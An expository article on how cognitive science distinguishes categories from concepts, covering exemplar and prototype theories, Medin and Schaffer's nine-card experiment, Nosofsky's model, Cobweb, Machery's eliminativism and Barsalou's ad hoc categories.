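# Categories and Concepts in Cognitive Science: How the Two Are Told Apart

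## What "category" and "concept" mean

In cognitive science, roughly speaking, a category is a grouping of things that someone treats as alike, and a concept is a mental representation of a class or thing, meaning something in the mind that stands for it. Much of what people do with their knowledge depends on both. In an example from *Concepts and Categories* (Rips, Smith and Medin, 2012), someone who recognises an unfamiliar cylinder as a flashlight can infer that it has batteries and a switch and will produce a beam of light.

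Many authors use the two words interchangeably, and those who distinguish them do so in different ways. With apples, for example, there are the apples themselves, the particular apples a person remembers, some of which come to mind when she sees another, and what she knows about apples in general, such as that they grow on trees and have a core with pips. Most psychologists call the apples themselves the category and whatever she has in her head about them the concept. In 2018, a group of researchers working mostly on robots proposed instead that the category is the grouping by remembered examples and the concept is only the general, lasting knowledge.

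### The things and the idea of them

In mainstream usage, concepts are mental representations, and "what they refer to are categories", as Rips and colleagues write. The psychologist Gregory Murphy, in *Categories and Concepts*, an introductory text on the teaching site Noba, gives the example of trucks: there is a category of trucks in the world, and he also has a concept of trucks in his head. The distinction is useful when the two don't match. A child who thinks all apples are red has a faulty concept of apples, but the category still includes the green ones.

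A category in this sense need not be interesting. Murphy counts the things on his desk (dust, papers, a monitor, two pens, a cup and an orange) as a category, since one can treat them as equivalent in some way. But you learn very little about something from knowing it is on his desk, whereas you learn a lot from knowing it is a truck.

Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho (2012), in *Concepts and Categorization*, accept that categories are outside the head and concepts inside it, and then ask which come first. If categories already exist in the world, learning a concept means building a mental structure that predicts which things belong together. But one can also start from concepts and treat categories as the result of applying them. An extreme version of this view holds that the world doesn't come divided into rocks, dogs and tables. Current research can lean toward the second view while keeping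 the standard definition. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* (2024) defines a concept as "a mental representation of a category", but then describes categories as something individuals construct to organise their own experience, which would make categories partly mental too.

"Concept" is also ambiguous. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates two things that psychologists and philosophers call concepts. One is a mental representation that works a bit like a word: it refers to birds, say, and can be combined with others to form thoughts. The other is the body of information about birds that a thinker uses to recognise them and draw inferences. The entry calls the representation a "concept" and the information a "conception". A person planning to hunt birds and a person planning to keep them as pets then use the same concept but different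 conceptions.

The meaning of "concept" matters a good deal for any claim that concepts are stable. If a concept is the word-like element, it can easily stay the same across occasions while the information it gives access to changes. If a concept is the information itself, an experiment could show that it is not stable. Most of the psychological evidence concerns the information.

### The 2018 proposal

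The narrower usage comes from Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, a survey of how people and robots might come to use symbols. Taniguchi and colleagues noticed that researchers, even within cognitive science, often use "concept" and "category" interchangeably, and they offered what they call a practical solution.

Taniguchi and colleagues describe a category as "an exemplar-based idea" that corresponds to the thing a sign refers to. Perceiving or thinking of that thing calls up exemplars, which are particular instances or stored memories of them. An agent can form categories from sensory and motor information alone, without labels, and it infers what belongs to a category from the features that determine it. Context influences this inference. Some categories, like fruit and cars, hardly change, but an agent can also form what psychologists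 call ad hoc categories on the spot, such as things to take on a camping trip.

A concept, by contrast, is a "context-independent internal representation embedded in long-term memory". Long-term memory is the lasting store of knowledge, as opposed to whatever a person has in mind at the moment. Taniguchi and colleagues then add two abilities. The first is prediction across the senses, which they take from the theory of perceptual symbol systems. That theory holds that concepts consist of stored traces of perception rather than abstract tokens. Someone who hears the word "apple" can infer a colour, a shape and a taste, and someone who sees and tastes the fruit can infer the name. The second is the ability to extract the "semantic essence" of the category and connect it to language. For this reason, they deny that a program has a concept of Go if it plays superbly but nobody can extract its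 strategy from its network in words.

Storage in long-term memory would not by itself distinguish a concept from a category. According to the survey, an agent can store categories there too, but they are not static, because contact with new objects and events keeps updating them. Telling the two apart would therefore depend on stability or one of the added abilities.

Taniguchi's group also presents context-independence as how people "usually" regard concepts, which is doubtful. In *The Classical View*, a chapter of their 1981 book, Smith and Medin do describe something like it. In the theory they reconstruct, a concept is a single summary description of a whole class, and the same summary is "always retrieved and examined" when someone decides whether an item is a fruit. But they go on to question this theory, and they don't present it as a definition that everyone accepts. More recent definitions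 are looser. For *What we mean when we say semantic* (2024), Reilly, Shain and colleagues had 52 scholars from psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy vote on a glossary. Of these, 98 percent agreed on a definition of concepts as units of knowledge in long-term memory that are relatively stable "(but not static)", the same words Taniguchi's group had used for categories.

In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) lists thirteen operations that concepts support across psychology, animal research and AI. One is contextualization, the capacity of a concept's meaning to shift systematically with its surroundings, as "zebra" does between the animal and "zebra crossing". Shani therefore counts shifting with context as part of what a concept is for, whereas under the 2018 definition it is a sign that something is a category.

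Robotics researchers also had no settled usage before the 2018 survey. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), an earlier survey of the same field, describes a robot that forms an object category from sight, sound and touch. When the robot sees a bottle or a cymbal, it can use the category to infer how the object would sound and feel. The 2018 survey instead treats that ability as the crucial function of a concept.

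### Machery's definition

The philosopher Edouard Machery gave the most careful version of the idea that long-term storage is a mark of concepts. His book *Doing without Concepts* appeared in 2009, and Machery's *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010) condenses it. A concept of *x*, on this account, is a body of information about *x* that meets two conditions:

1. It resides in long-term memory.
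2. The processes behind most, if not all, of the higher cognitive abilities use it by default when they lead to judgments about *x*.

The higher abilities include categorising, reasoning, drawing analogies and understanding language. Machery counts a body of information as a concept only if these abilities share it. Knowledge about dogs qualifies, because people use it when they classify an animal as a dog, generalise about dogs and read a sentence about one. Implicit knowledge of English grammar doesn't, because only the processes that parse and produce sentences can use it.

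The key phrase is "by default." Default information is what the mind presumes to be relevant and retrieves spontaneously. Everything else a person knows about the subject is background knowledge, which she can call on when the default information isn't enough. Most people's concept of apples presumably includes the facts that they are edible and grow on trees. Many of the same people know that apple pips contain a compound that can release cyanide, but this knowledge stays in the background until somebody eats a few pips. A concept is therefore only part of what someone knows about a subject. Machery notes that several researchers deny that any information comes to mind by default in this way.

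Under this definition, the information that makes up a concept can vary over time and between people, and it can be unclear whether a given fact belongs to it. One person can also have several concepts of the same thing. According to Machery, two pieces of information belong to different concepts if retrieving one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgments that the person holds to be equally authoritative. For example, the beliefs that grandmothers have gray hair and that grandmothers are mothers of parents lead to conflicting judgments about a young-looking grandmother. But most people let the second belief overrule the first, so both can belong to a single concept.

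Like the 2018 survey's definition, this one involves long-term memory, but the two share little else. Under this one, someone can have a concept without being able to predict a taste from a word or put anything into language. Remembered examples can also count, as long as people retrieve them by default. Machery concludes, in a separate argument, that psychologists should probably drop the notion of concept altogether.

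### What happens to a theory of stored examples

The choice of words matters for exemplar theory, one of the main theories in the field, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978. According to this theory, people learn a category by remembering examples of it, without forming a general description. To classify a new fruit, they unconsciously compare it with the apples, pears and other fruits they remember, add up the similarities for each group, and choose the group with the highest total. According to the rival prototype theory, people store a summary of the features typical of the category's members and give the common features more weight.

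In the mainstream usage both are theories of concepts, since both are about what in people's heads lets them recognise apples. In *Theories*, a chapter of *The Big Book of Concepts*, Murphy (2002) explains that on the exemplar view a person's concept of dogs is the set of dogs that the person remembers. He adds that "in some sense, there is no real concept", because nothing in memory stands for all dogs at once. In a later paper, *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?* (2016), he concluded that in a broad sense there isn't one.

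In their 2018 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues define a category as remembered examples plus an inference about what belongs with them. By this definition, exemplar theory is a theory of categories and does not yet explain concepts. Suppose an experiment shows that people sort apples from pears purely by comparing them with remembered fruit. A mainstream psychologist can report that the concept of an apple is a collection of memories, while a psychologist who follows the survey can agree about everything that happened in the experiment and report that people did the task with a category and without using a concept.

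A model can also store both instances and concepts, with only a difference of degree between them. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (2026) describes Cobweb, a computer model of concept formation from 1987, whose long-term memory holds both. An instance is a list of attributes and their values, such as one apple that is red and sour. A concept gives a probability for every value each attribute can take, so apples in general might be red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.3. A single remembered apple is then an extremely specific concept, with nearly all the probability on one value of each attribute, so the question of whether such a system stores exemplars or concepts has no yes-or-no answer.

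Writers also use "concept" differently when they discuss animals and infants. Fuchs (2026), in *The experiential basis of concepts*, uses language to separate concepts from categories. Babies in their first months already tell dogs from cats and furniture from cars, and Fuchs calls these groupings categories. Linguistic concepts come later, naming the categories and refining them, so that dogs are divided into terriers and sheepdogs. Murphy, however, is willing to say that infants have concepts and that squirrels may have one of predators. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, animal researchers who use the word often only want to know whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, notes that psychologists have also applied "concept" to learning from purely perceptual features and to categorisation by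 other species. Anyone who asks whether pigeons have concepts therefore needs to say what a pigeon would have to do to count as having one.

### Six criteria, and the trouble with "context"

Setting the labels aside, we can list the criteria that different authors have used to identify a concept. Experiments on people, animals or machines can provide evidence about six of them.

1. Storage in long-term memory. The information outlasts the task and the moment. Machery, the 2018 survey and the 2024 glossary all include this one.
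2. Sameness across contexts. The same representation, or at least the same core of information, comes into play whatever the surroundings. This is the survey's "context-independent", and Machery's default use is a weaker relative of it, because it leaves room for additions from background knowledge.
3. Extension beyond the examples learned. Someone who learns that one classroom projector has a halogen bulb will expect the same of other projectors, which is Murphy's illustration. Shani calls this operation generalization and defines it as extending a concept from limited instances to new ones.
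4. Use when no example is present. People plan with apples, remember them and wonder about them with no apple in sight. For Fuchs, dealing with absent or merely possible objects is what sets higher cognition apart from perception and action.
5. Cross-modal prediction, or inferring what one sense would report from what another sense reports, as when the look of an apple leads someone to expect a taste.
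6. Statability. Whoever has the concept can put its content into words. Taniguchi and colleagues don't require that anyone actually does so, only that it is possible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science disagrees, and holds that people seem to have concepts for which they lack a word and which they cannot readily express.

Nobody has shown that these six occur together. A machine might predict across the senses but be unable to state anything, and a person might recite the definition of a fruit but be unable to pick it out in a market.

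The second criterion also has a problem, because "context" means different things in different kinds of study. In sorting experiments, the context of a feature is largely the other features of the same item. The redness of an apple, for example, counts for more or less depending on its shape. In research on ad hoc categories, the context is a goal, such as packing for a trip. In psychological studies of word meaning, it is the surrounding sentence. In recordings from single brain cells, it may be the picture or event in which a person appears, and for a language model it is the prompt, the text the model is given. The 2018 survey uses the word more broadly, to include the beliefs that a speaker and a listener share when one asks the other for a cup.

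A representation can stay the same across one kind of context and change with another. Someone may call to mind much the same knowledge of apples whether she reads about an apple pie or an apple tree, yet rank apples quite differently when she needs something to throw. So a claim that concepts are context-independent is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of context.

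## Sorting items by remembered examples

In the narrowest sense, a feature's context is the other features of the same item. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, built their exemplar theory on this sense of context. If the theory is right, people in their experiment used a category without relying on a summary of it.

### Nine cards and a rule

The materials were index cards with geometric figures on them. The cards varied in colour, form, size and number of figures, with two possible values for each, so a four-digit code can describe any card. If 1 stands for red, triangle, large and single, then 1110 is a card with two large red triangles, and 1010 is a card with two large red circles. (The coding changed from one participant to the next, so that an eye-catching colour or shape couldn't distort the results.)

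Participants had to learn that five cards belonged to category A and four to category B:

- A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

No single feature determines a card's category, but the A cards mostly have 1s and the B cards mostly have 0s. The prototype of A, the card with A's most common value on every feature, is therefore 1111, a single large red triangle. Participants never saw that card while they were learning.

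Medin and Schaffer's rule for similarity is multiplication. Start with 1, and multiply by a number *s* between 0 and 1 for every feature on which two cards differ. The probability of answering "A" is then the card's total similarity to the A cards, divided by its total similarity to all nine. Here are the sums for two of the A cards when *s* is .2:

| Remembered card | Similarity to 1010 | Similarity to 1110 |
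|---|---|---|
| A: 1110 | .2 | 1 |
| A: 1010 | 1 | .2 |
| A: 1011 | .2 | .04 |
| A: 1101 | .008 | .04 |
| A: 0111 | .008 | .04 |
| **Total for A** | **1.416** | **1.320** |
| B: 1100 | .04 | .2 |
| B: 0110 | .04 | .2 |
| B: 0001 | .008 | .0016 |
| B: 0000 | .04 | .008 |
| **Total for B** | **.128** | **.410** |
| **Probability of "A"** | **.92** | **.76** |

The card with two large red triangles is sorted less accurately because it differs by only one feature from two B cards, the one with two small red triangles and the one with two large green triangles. The card with two large red circles differs by one feature from two A cards and from no B card.

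Prototype theory can't predict this order. The card 1110 shares three features with the prototype 1111, while 1010 shares only two. Learners may give some features more weight than others, such as colour over size, but no weighting makes 1110 the worse A card. At best, the theory predicts a tie, if the learner ignores form altogether.

Because the model multiplies similarities, one remembered item that matches closely counts for more than several that match loosely. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways, but nobody mistakes it for one because the single mismatch of being inanimate brings the product close to zero. Multiplication also makes a feature's value as evidence depend on the other features present. In the model, changing circles to triangles lowers the chance of "A" from .92 to .76 for two large red figures. The same change raises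 it from .62 to .82 for one small red figure, partly because people had studied the triangle version of that card.

### What the learners did

Thirty-two volunteers went through the nine cards up to 16 times, with feedback after every answer. On average they made 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, a statistically reliable difference in the direction that exemplar theory predicts. Afterwards they sorted all 16 possible cards without feedback. They put 1010 in A 88 percent of the time and 1110 in A 78 percent, but this difference wasn't reliable.

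On the same test, participants put the unstudied prototype, 1111, in A 94 percent of the time. The exemplar rule gives nearly the same result without a stored prototype, although psychologists had long read such results as evidence for one. With *s* at .2, the rule gives a probability of .90, because 1111 is one feature away from four of the A cards and at least two away from every B card.

A second version used schematic faces that differed in the eyes, nose and mouth, and its results were weaker. Participants made 5.5 errors on the 1110 face and 4.2 on the 1010 face, but the difference was reliable only among the 14 of 32 who mastered the task. All 14 responded faster to the 1010 face.

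In another of Medin and Schaffer's experiments, with six cards, people's ratings of studied cards fell from 5.3 to 4.4 after a week, on a scale where 6 means a confident correct answer. Their ratings of new cards barely moved, from 3.9 to 3.8. The usual explanation for this pattern was that people remember a prototype longer than they remember particular examples. Medin and Schaffer instead let *s* rise as memories become harder to tell apart. If *s* rises from .1 to .4 on the nine cards, the predicted probability of a correct answer falls from .90 to .69 for the studied card 0111, but only from .95 to .81 for the unstudied 1111. The six-card experiment also suggests that memories of the cards lasted at least a week, so storage in long-term memory can't be what distinguishes a concept from a collection of examples.

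### Nosofsky's general version

The 1978 rule only handles features that match or don't. Real apples vary by degrees in colour and size. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky therefore extended the rule to continuous features in 1986, and the result, the generalized context model, became the standard exemplar model. It places every item *i* at a point in a space of features:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s_{ia}}{\sum_{a \in A} s_{ia} + \sum_{b \in B} s_{ib}}$$

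$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}} \qquad d_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{m} w_m\,|x_{im} - x_{jm}|^{r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

The first line is the same choice rule as before. In the second, $x_{im}$ is the value of item *i* on feature *m*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items *i* and *j*. The weights $w_m$, which add up to 1, represent how much attention the learner gives each feature. *r* sets how differences on separate features combine (with *r* = 1 they add up), and *c* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The full model also allows for a bias towards one of the answers.

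For two-valued features and *r* = 1, this is the same as Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Equal weights of ¼ and a *c* of 6.44 give a similarity of .2 for each mismatch, which reproduces the table above.

The attention weights can change the model's predictions a lot. On the nine cards, form is nearly useless, since three of the five A cards and two of the four B cards show triangles. The other three features are enough to sort the cards, because every A card has at least two 1s among them and every B card has at most one. A learner who notices this and splits all her attention between colour, size and number can no longer tell 1110 from 1010, and the model puts both in A with probability .90. Because the weights can vary, the model can fit many kinds of learner, but it is also hard to refute with any single result.

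The same stored examples may explain more than sorting. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* adds up an item's similarity to everything in memory, whatever its category, and uses the total to predict whether people will think they have seen the item before. It explores the same idea for typicality, or how good an example of its category an item seems. With the nine studied cards in memory and *s* at .2, the total is .93 for the unstudied 1111 and between .74 and .77 for the other six unstudied cards. When the experimenters asked whether each card was old or new, none of the 32 participants identified 1111 as new.

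### How much rests on the nine cards

J. David Smith and John Paul Minda found that much of the evidence for exemplar theory came from this one arrangement of five A items and four B items. In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), they reanalysed 30 data sets that used it, from eight articles published over 20 years. They argued that the design encourages people to memorise the items, because the categories are badly structured and hard to learn and the items are few. In the 1978 experiment, 13 of the 32 people never got through the nine cards without a mistake.

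Smith and Minda also argued that exemplar models fit the 30 data sets better only because they reproduce people's advantage on the items used in training. A prototype model does just as well if it also gets a bonus for familiar items. Medin and Schaffer's own results offer some support for this. They compared their exemplar model with a broad class of models that add up the evidence feature by feature, including prototype theory. On errors during learning, the exemplar model's predictions had a rank correlation of .99 with the data, against .81 for the rival. On the final sorting test, where the rival had a bonus for studied cards, the correlations were .81 for the exemplar model and .79 for the rival. Smith and Minda also reported that the key prediction, that people should do better on 1010 than on 1110, doesn't hold across the 30 data sets as a whole.

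Nosofsky (2000), in *Exemplar representation without generalization?*, replied that many of the 30 data sets came from experiments that couldn't properly tell the models apart. He also objected to the alternative, in which remembering an item helps people sort only that exact item and nothing similar to it. Medin and Schaffer's six-card experiment supports his second objection. Some of the new cards closely resembled two studied A cards and no B card, while others resembled one card from each category. People sorted the first group more readily, though feature-by-feature models predict no difference. Rote memory can't explain this result, because nobody had studied any of those cards. But Smith and Minda's worry about odd designs applies to this experiment too, since one B card shared three of its four features with the A prototype.

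Even if learners found 1010 easier than 1110 every time, that wouldn't show that they remember individual cards. Suppose a learner remembers no cards and only keeps a tally of how often each pair of features appeared in each category. The card 1010 contains six pairs, such as red with circle and red with large. Together, those pairs occurred 12 times among the A cards and 3 times among the B cards. For 1110 the figures are 12 and 6, so this learner would also find 1010 easier. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that models which count combinations share most of their own model's predictions. They saw a serious difficulty when some features stand out more than others. If people notice colour more than form, for example, it isn't clear how much the tally for colour and form together should grow. They also found the bookkeeping heavy, with 15 counters to update for every four-feature card, but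 they thought such problems could probably be overcome. Their result rules out summaries that record features one at a time, but not summaries that record combinations.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond the laboratory. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, accept that exemplar models do better on artificial categories with complicated boundaries. For natural images, they cite a study by Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, with 10,000 pictures and over 500,000 human decisions, in which this advantage did not hold. Nosofsky's group got an exemplar model to classify real rocks, but the model relied on people's judgments of how similar the rocks were, or on features from geology textbooks. Bennett and Gobet object that this leaves out how experts come to see those similarities.

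### Learning to sort and having a concept

Murphy (2016) makes a broader argument. He accepts that people use exemplars in some judgments and in category-learning experiments. But he reviews well-known findings about concepts and notes that nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation for them. For some of these findings, he finds it hard to see how one could work.

Metapsychology's review of *The Big Book of Concepts* suggests which findings Murphy has in mind. One is the basic level, people's preference for calling something a chair rather than furniture or a desk chair. Another is induction, as when someone learns a fact about one apple and expects it to be true of others. A third is concept learning in infants. Murphy adds that everyday categories have many members and a rich structure, and are easier to learn than the ones psychologists invent, so it isn't clear how much we can learn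 about the concept of a chair from experiments with nine cards.

Exemplar theories have difficulty explaining how people store general facts. Someone who reads that apple trees belong to the rose family has learned something about apples in general but has met no new apple, so it is unclear which of her remembered apples should store the fact. The textbook section *Theories of Concept Representation* concludes from cases like this that a theory must allow for a summary separate from the memory of examples. An exemplar theorist could reply that she attaches the fact to every apple she remembers, or works it out afresh whenever the question comes up, but either reply depends heavily on whatever lets her pick out all the apples at once.

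Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, discusses Murphy's suggestion that exemplar effects can occur even if no exemplar theory is true. A summary that records which features occur together, as the tally of pairs does, will behave as if it contained particular examples, because an example is itself a pattern of features that occur together. Barsalou thinks such summaries naturally explain both exemplar and prototype effects.

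Medin and Schaffer made a weaker claim than the one Murphy denies. They proposed that people judge category membership from remembered examples, but said that information about the category as a whole may also exist, particularly for natural categories, where parents and teachers often state it outright. On that reading, their theory is compatible with Murphy's objection. A person might use remembered examples to tell apples from pears and still have general knowledge about apples that she uses for other things.

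### People who seem to do both

In a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda, 16 people learned to sort 14 six-letter nonsense words into two categories, with two possible letters in each position. Most words in a category differed from its prototype by one letter, but one word in each was an exception that looked almost exactly like the other category's prototype. For example, with the two letters written as 0 and 1, 111101 belonged with 000000. As MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, people at first put the exceptions in the wrong category, as they would if they were comparing each word with the prototypes. About halfway through the 560 trials they began to get the exceptions right on average, which requires some memory of the particular words. Smith and Minda concluded that people shift from prototypes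 towards exemplars with practice.

Several models allow for such mixtures. In SUSTAIN, which Bennett and Gobet describe, a category consists of a few clusters, more than one prototype but far fewer than all the examples. The model starts simple and adds a cluster only after a surprise, such as a wrong prediction. Bennett and Gobet's own model, CogAct, is similarly economical but uses chunks, familiar patterns that the mind stores and recognises as units. It learns simple logical rules as well as literature, chess and music from raw data. It also aims to match the judgments of individual people, whereas most earlier work fitted averages.

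Brain imaging gives some support to the idea of a mixture. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) showed people cartoon animals from two made-up species and scanned their brains while they sorted old and new animals. The researchers calculated how similar each animal was to the species prototypes and to the animals people had studied, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with either measure.

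The researchers found both prototype and exemplar signals in the brain. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the front of the brain) and the front part of the hippocampus tracked the prototype model's values, while activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes tracked the exemplar model's. People sorted studied animals correctly 83 percent of the time and equally typical new ones 77 percent, a difference that a pure prototype model can't explain. Yet the prototype model fitted most people's answers better by the end. In the final test, only the prototype brain signal remained.

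These results helped to reconcile two earlier studies, one that had found only exemplar signals in the brain and one that had found only prototype signals. But where in the brain each kind of signal occurs is still uncertain. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* also found both in the same individuals, this time with abstract patterns from a single category. Prototype signals were in visual and parietal areas, and exemplar information was in the hippocampus. The analysis gave evidence against prototypes in the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The method is also limited, because activity that rises with similarity to the studied animals would be expected both from a region that stores those animals and from one that stores which features go together.

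### Examples and summaries in one tree

If people use both prototypes and exemplars, do they need two systems to do it? The Cobweb program arranges its concepts in a tree. The top node summarises everything the program has encountered, nodes further down summarise smaller groups, and each leaf at the bottom covers a single example. MacLellan and colleagues treat the leaves as exemplars and the nodes in between as prototypes.

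A new card enters at the top and works its way down. At each branch the program has four options:

1. Put the card into one of the existing groups.
2. Start a new group for it.
3. Merge the two groups most like it and put the card in the result.
4. Split the most similar group and move its subgroups up a level.

The program chooses the option that makes a card's group most informative about the card's features. To sort a card, it treats the label "A" or "B" as a missing feature. It averages the predictions of up to 100 nodes that match the card well, including both leaves and summaries, and gives better matches more weight. The groups it forms needn't correspond to A and B.

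MacLellan and colleagues ran this program on the nine cards with 32 simulated learners. Its predictions were nearly identical to those of Medin and Schaffer's model, including the advantage of 1010 over 1110. The program also reproduced the shift in the nonsense-word experiment, where learners get the exceptions wrong at first and right with practice. *Cobweb* (2024) had already reported both exemplar-like and prototype-like learning in the same program.

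The program's success depends partly on a setting called α, the number of imaginary observations it adds for every feature value before it has learned anything. If a leaf contains one red card, the program estimates the probability that a card matching that leaf is red as (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). With α at .1 the estimate is .92, so a single example has a large effect. With α at 2 it is .60, and the program has to rely on larger groups. MacLellan and colleagues used .1 for the nine cards and 2 for the nonsense words. They report that when α is below about .6, the program gets the exceptions right from the start and the shift disappears. The program also learns much faster than people do. The simulated learners needed two passes through the nine cards on average, while many of the volunteers failed after 16.

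*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) describes a similar idea in diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by removing noise. Mathematically, adding noise to the training pictures replaces each one with a bump of probability. With little noise, each picture has its own peak. More noise widens the bumps until they merge into a few broad peaks, each close to the prototype of a whole class. For images of handwritten digits and clothing, the hierarchy of peaks was consistent with the trees that Cobweb builds.

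Nosofsky built his formula as a pure exemplar model, but it can also behave as if the learner had stored a summary of the category. The formula adds up an item's similarity to each remembered example, and *c* sets how finely the learner tells the examples apart. When *c* is small enough, the examples blend together, and the same memories that could act like a list act like a summary instead.

### Whether to drop the word "concept"

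Machery argues that prototype theories, exemplar theories and their rivals each describe a real kind of stored knowledge. In his view, none of them explains the full range of findings because none describes every kind.

Machery argues that for most categories, a person has several bodies of information in long-term memory. For apples, these would be memories of particular apples, a summary of what apples are typically like, and a "theory", which is knowledge that explains things such as why apples have pips. All of these can meet his definition of a concept, since the mind can retrieve any of them by default. But they contain different information, and he holds that people use them in different mental processes, so a discovery about one seldom applies to the others. A scientific term is useful when the things it covers have a lot in common. Machery argues that "concept" fails this test and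 has misled psychologists into looking for one theory where they need several. They should probably drop the word and talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

Much depends on whether the kinds are really separate. Tomatoes might pass Machery's own test, which looks for conflicting judgments of equal authority, since plenty of people would say that a tomato is a vegetable in one sense and a fruit in another. The nine cards help him less, because if a single tree can produce both prototype-like and exemplar-like behaviour, evidence of both doesn't show that the mind contains two kinds of thing. The conflicting brain maps don't settle the question either. "Theories" are his strongest case, because a table of feature probabilities can record that apples have pips but not why, and neither Cobweb nor the generalized context model can represent the reason.

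Weiskopf (2009), in *The plurality of concepts*, accepts much of the evidence but rejects Machery's conclusion that psychologists should give up the word "concept". He agrees that no single kind of representation can explain all the data, but thinks the conclusion rests on a mistaken assumption that concepts must be uniform. In his view a concept can be made up of several kinds of representation, so psychologists can admit the variety and keep the word. The disagreement is partly about what a scientific term is for. "Vehicle" is useful, although bicycles and ferries work on quite different principles, because it groups things by what they do. If "concept" likewise covers whatever lets people recognise apples, reason about them and talk about them, then finding several mechanisms underneath is no reason to give it up. Machery's complaint would still apply to anyone who expected the mechanisms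 to obey the same laws.

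## Categories made up for a single purpose

Medin and Schaffer's volunteers went through up to 16 rounds to learn which cards belonged together, but in daily life people often group things with no practice. Someone planning a picnic may think of apples as something to take, but she probably has no lasting idea of "things to take on a picnic" as she does of fruit. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, compared groupings like this with ordinary ones such as fruit, birds and furniture. His experiments are a good test of the storage criterion because they show what people can still do without a stored category.

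Barsalou defined ad hoc categories as those that cut across the way properties cluster in the world and that most people rarely or never think of.

The clusters are easy to see in animals. Something with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills, so birds look like a group even to someone with no particular purpose. By contrast, the things a person might take from her home during a fire, such as the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket, belong together only because she wants to save them. The dog has far more in common with a wolf than with the stereo.

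The other mark is a lack of established links in memory. In Barsalou's model, long-term memory is a network of links that get stronger with use. Some links run from a category to its members (fruit to apple) and others from the members to the category (apple to fruit). A third kind joins the category's properties to each other, which makes the category easier to find in memory. People who hardly ever think of a category have had no chance to build any of these links.

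The model also includes a process that compares two things while a person has both in mind. Their similarity goes up with the properties they share and down with the ones they don't. Barsalou assumed that the more an item resembles a person's idea of a category, the more typical it is of that category. Since the comparison doesn't depend on the links, he predicted that people would judge typicality just as well for ad hoc categories, but would do worse at listing their members, remembering them and working out what a set of members has in common.

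### Agreeing on good examples

Barsalou tested whether ad hoc categories have better and worse members or are plain lists whose items are all equally good examples. He gave 12 students eight short stories about people with goals. In one story, the Mafia has a contract out to kill a man called Roy, who lives in Las Vegas. The students then saw the category "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and six options, including moving to the mountains of Mexico, moving to Reno and staying put. They circled the options they thought belonged and ranked all six from best to worst.

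The students' rankings agreed at .87, where 1 means perfect agreement. Part of this was agreement about which options belonged. But the students also agreed to some extent about the order of the clear members (.54), and even about which of the clearly wrong options were the most wrong (.37). Like ordinary categories, these had fuzzy boundaries. Barsalou included eight borderline options, such as Reno, and the students were split on five of them.

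A later experiment compared how much people agree about typicality in common and ad hoc categories. Twelve students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how typical six items were of each of nine common and nine ad hoc categories. The average correlation between two students' ratings was .50 for the common categories and .56 for the ad hoc ones. Another 12 students ranked the items instead, and the figures were .57 and .54. Neither difference was reliable.

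When researchers compare pairs of individuals, as Barsalou did, they find an agreement of about .5 for common categories too. Earlier studies had reported figures near .9 for common categories because, as Sôro (2019) explains in *Memory Illusions and the Malleability of Categorical Knowledge*, they compared the average ratings of two groups of people. Averages hide individual disagreement, and the larger the groups, the higher the correlation.

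### Listing, remembering and naming

On the other tasks, people did clearly worse with ad hoc categories. Barsalou asked 20 students for the first four members that came to mind for each of the 18 categories. The 80 answers per category included about 20 different items for the average common category and 37 for the average ad hoc one. The most popular answer came from 84 percent of the students in common categories and 56 percent in ad hoc ones. Another 12 students listed as many members as they could in 15 seconds, averaging 5.7 for common categories and 4.2 for ad hoc ones.

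For the memory experiment, 36 students studied 48 words in 12 groups of four. One third of them saw groups from common categories, such as potato, corn, celery and spinach. Another third saw groups from ad hoc categories, and the rest saw unrelated words such as grease, spider, admiral and copper. The name of the category came before each group, or a row of Xs if there was no category. Barsalou matched the three lists for how common the words were and how easy they were to picture. After three minutes of another task, the students wrote down every word they could remember:

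| Average per student | Unrelated words | Ad hoc | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | 33% | 42% | 58% |
| Groups with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 7.33 | 7.33 | 9.42 |
| Words recalled from each of those groups (of 4) | 2.15 | 2.72 | 2.94 |
| Words that weren't on the list | 1.08 | .92 | 2.42 |

The second row shows that students who had read the names of the ad hoc categories only minutes earlier retrieved no more of those groups than the other students did with random words. Barsalou concluded that the ad hoc categories had little or no representation in memory. With only 12 people in each condition, the exact match is partly luck, and even the advantage of common categories over random words (9.42 against 7.33) fell just short of being reliable.

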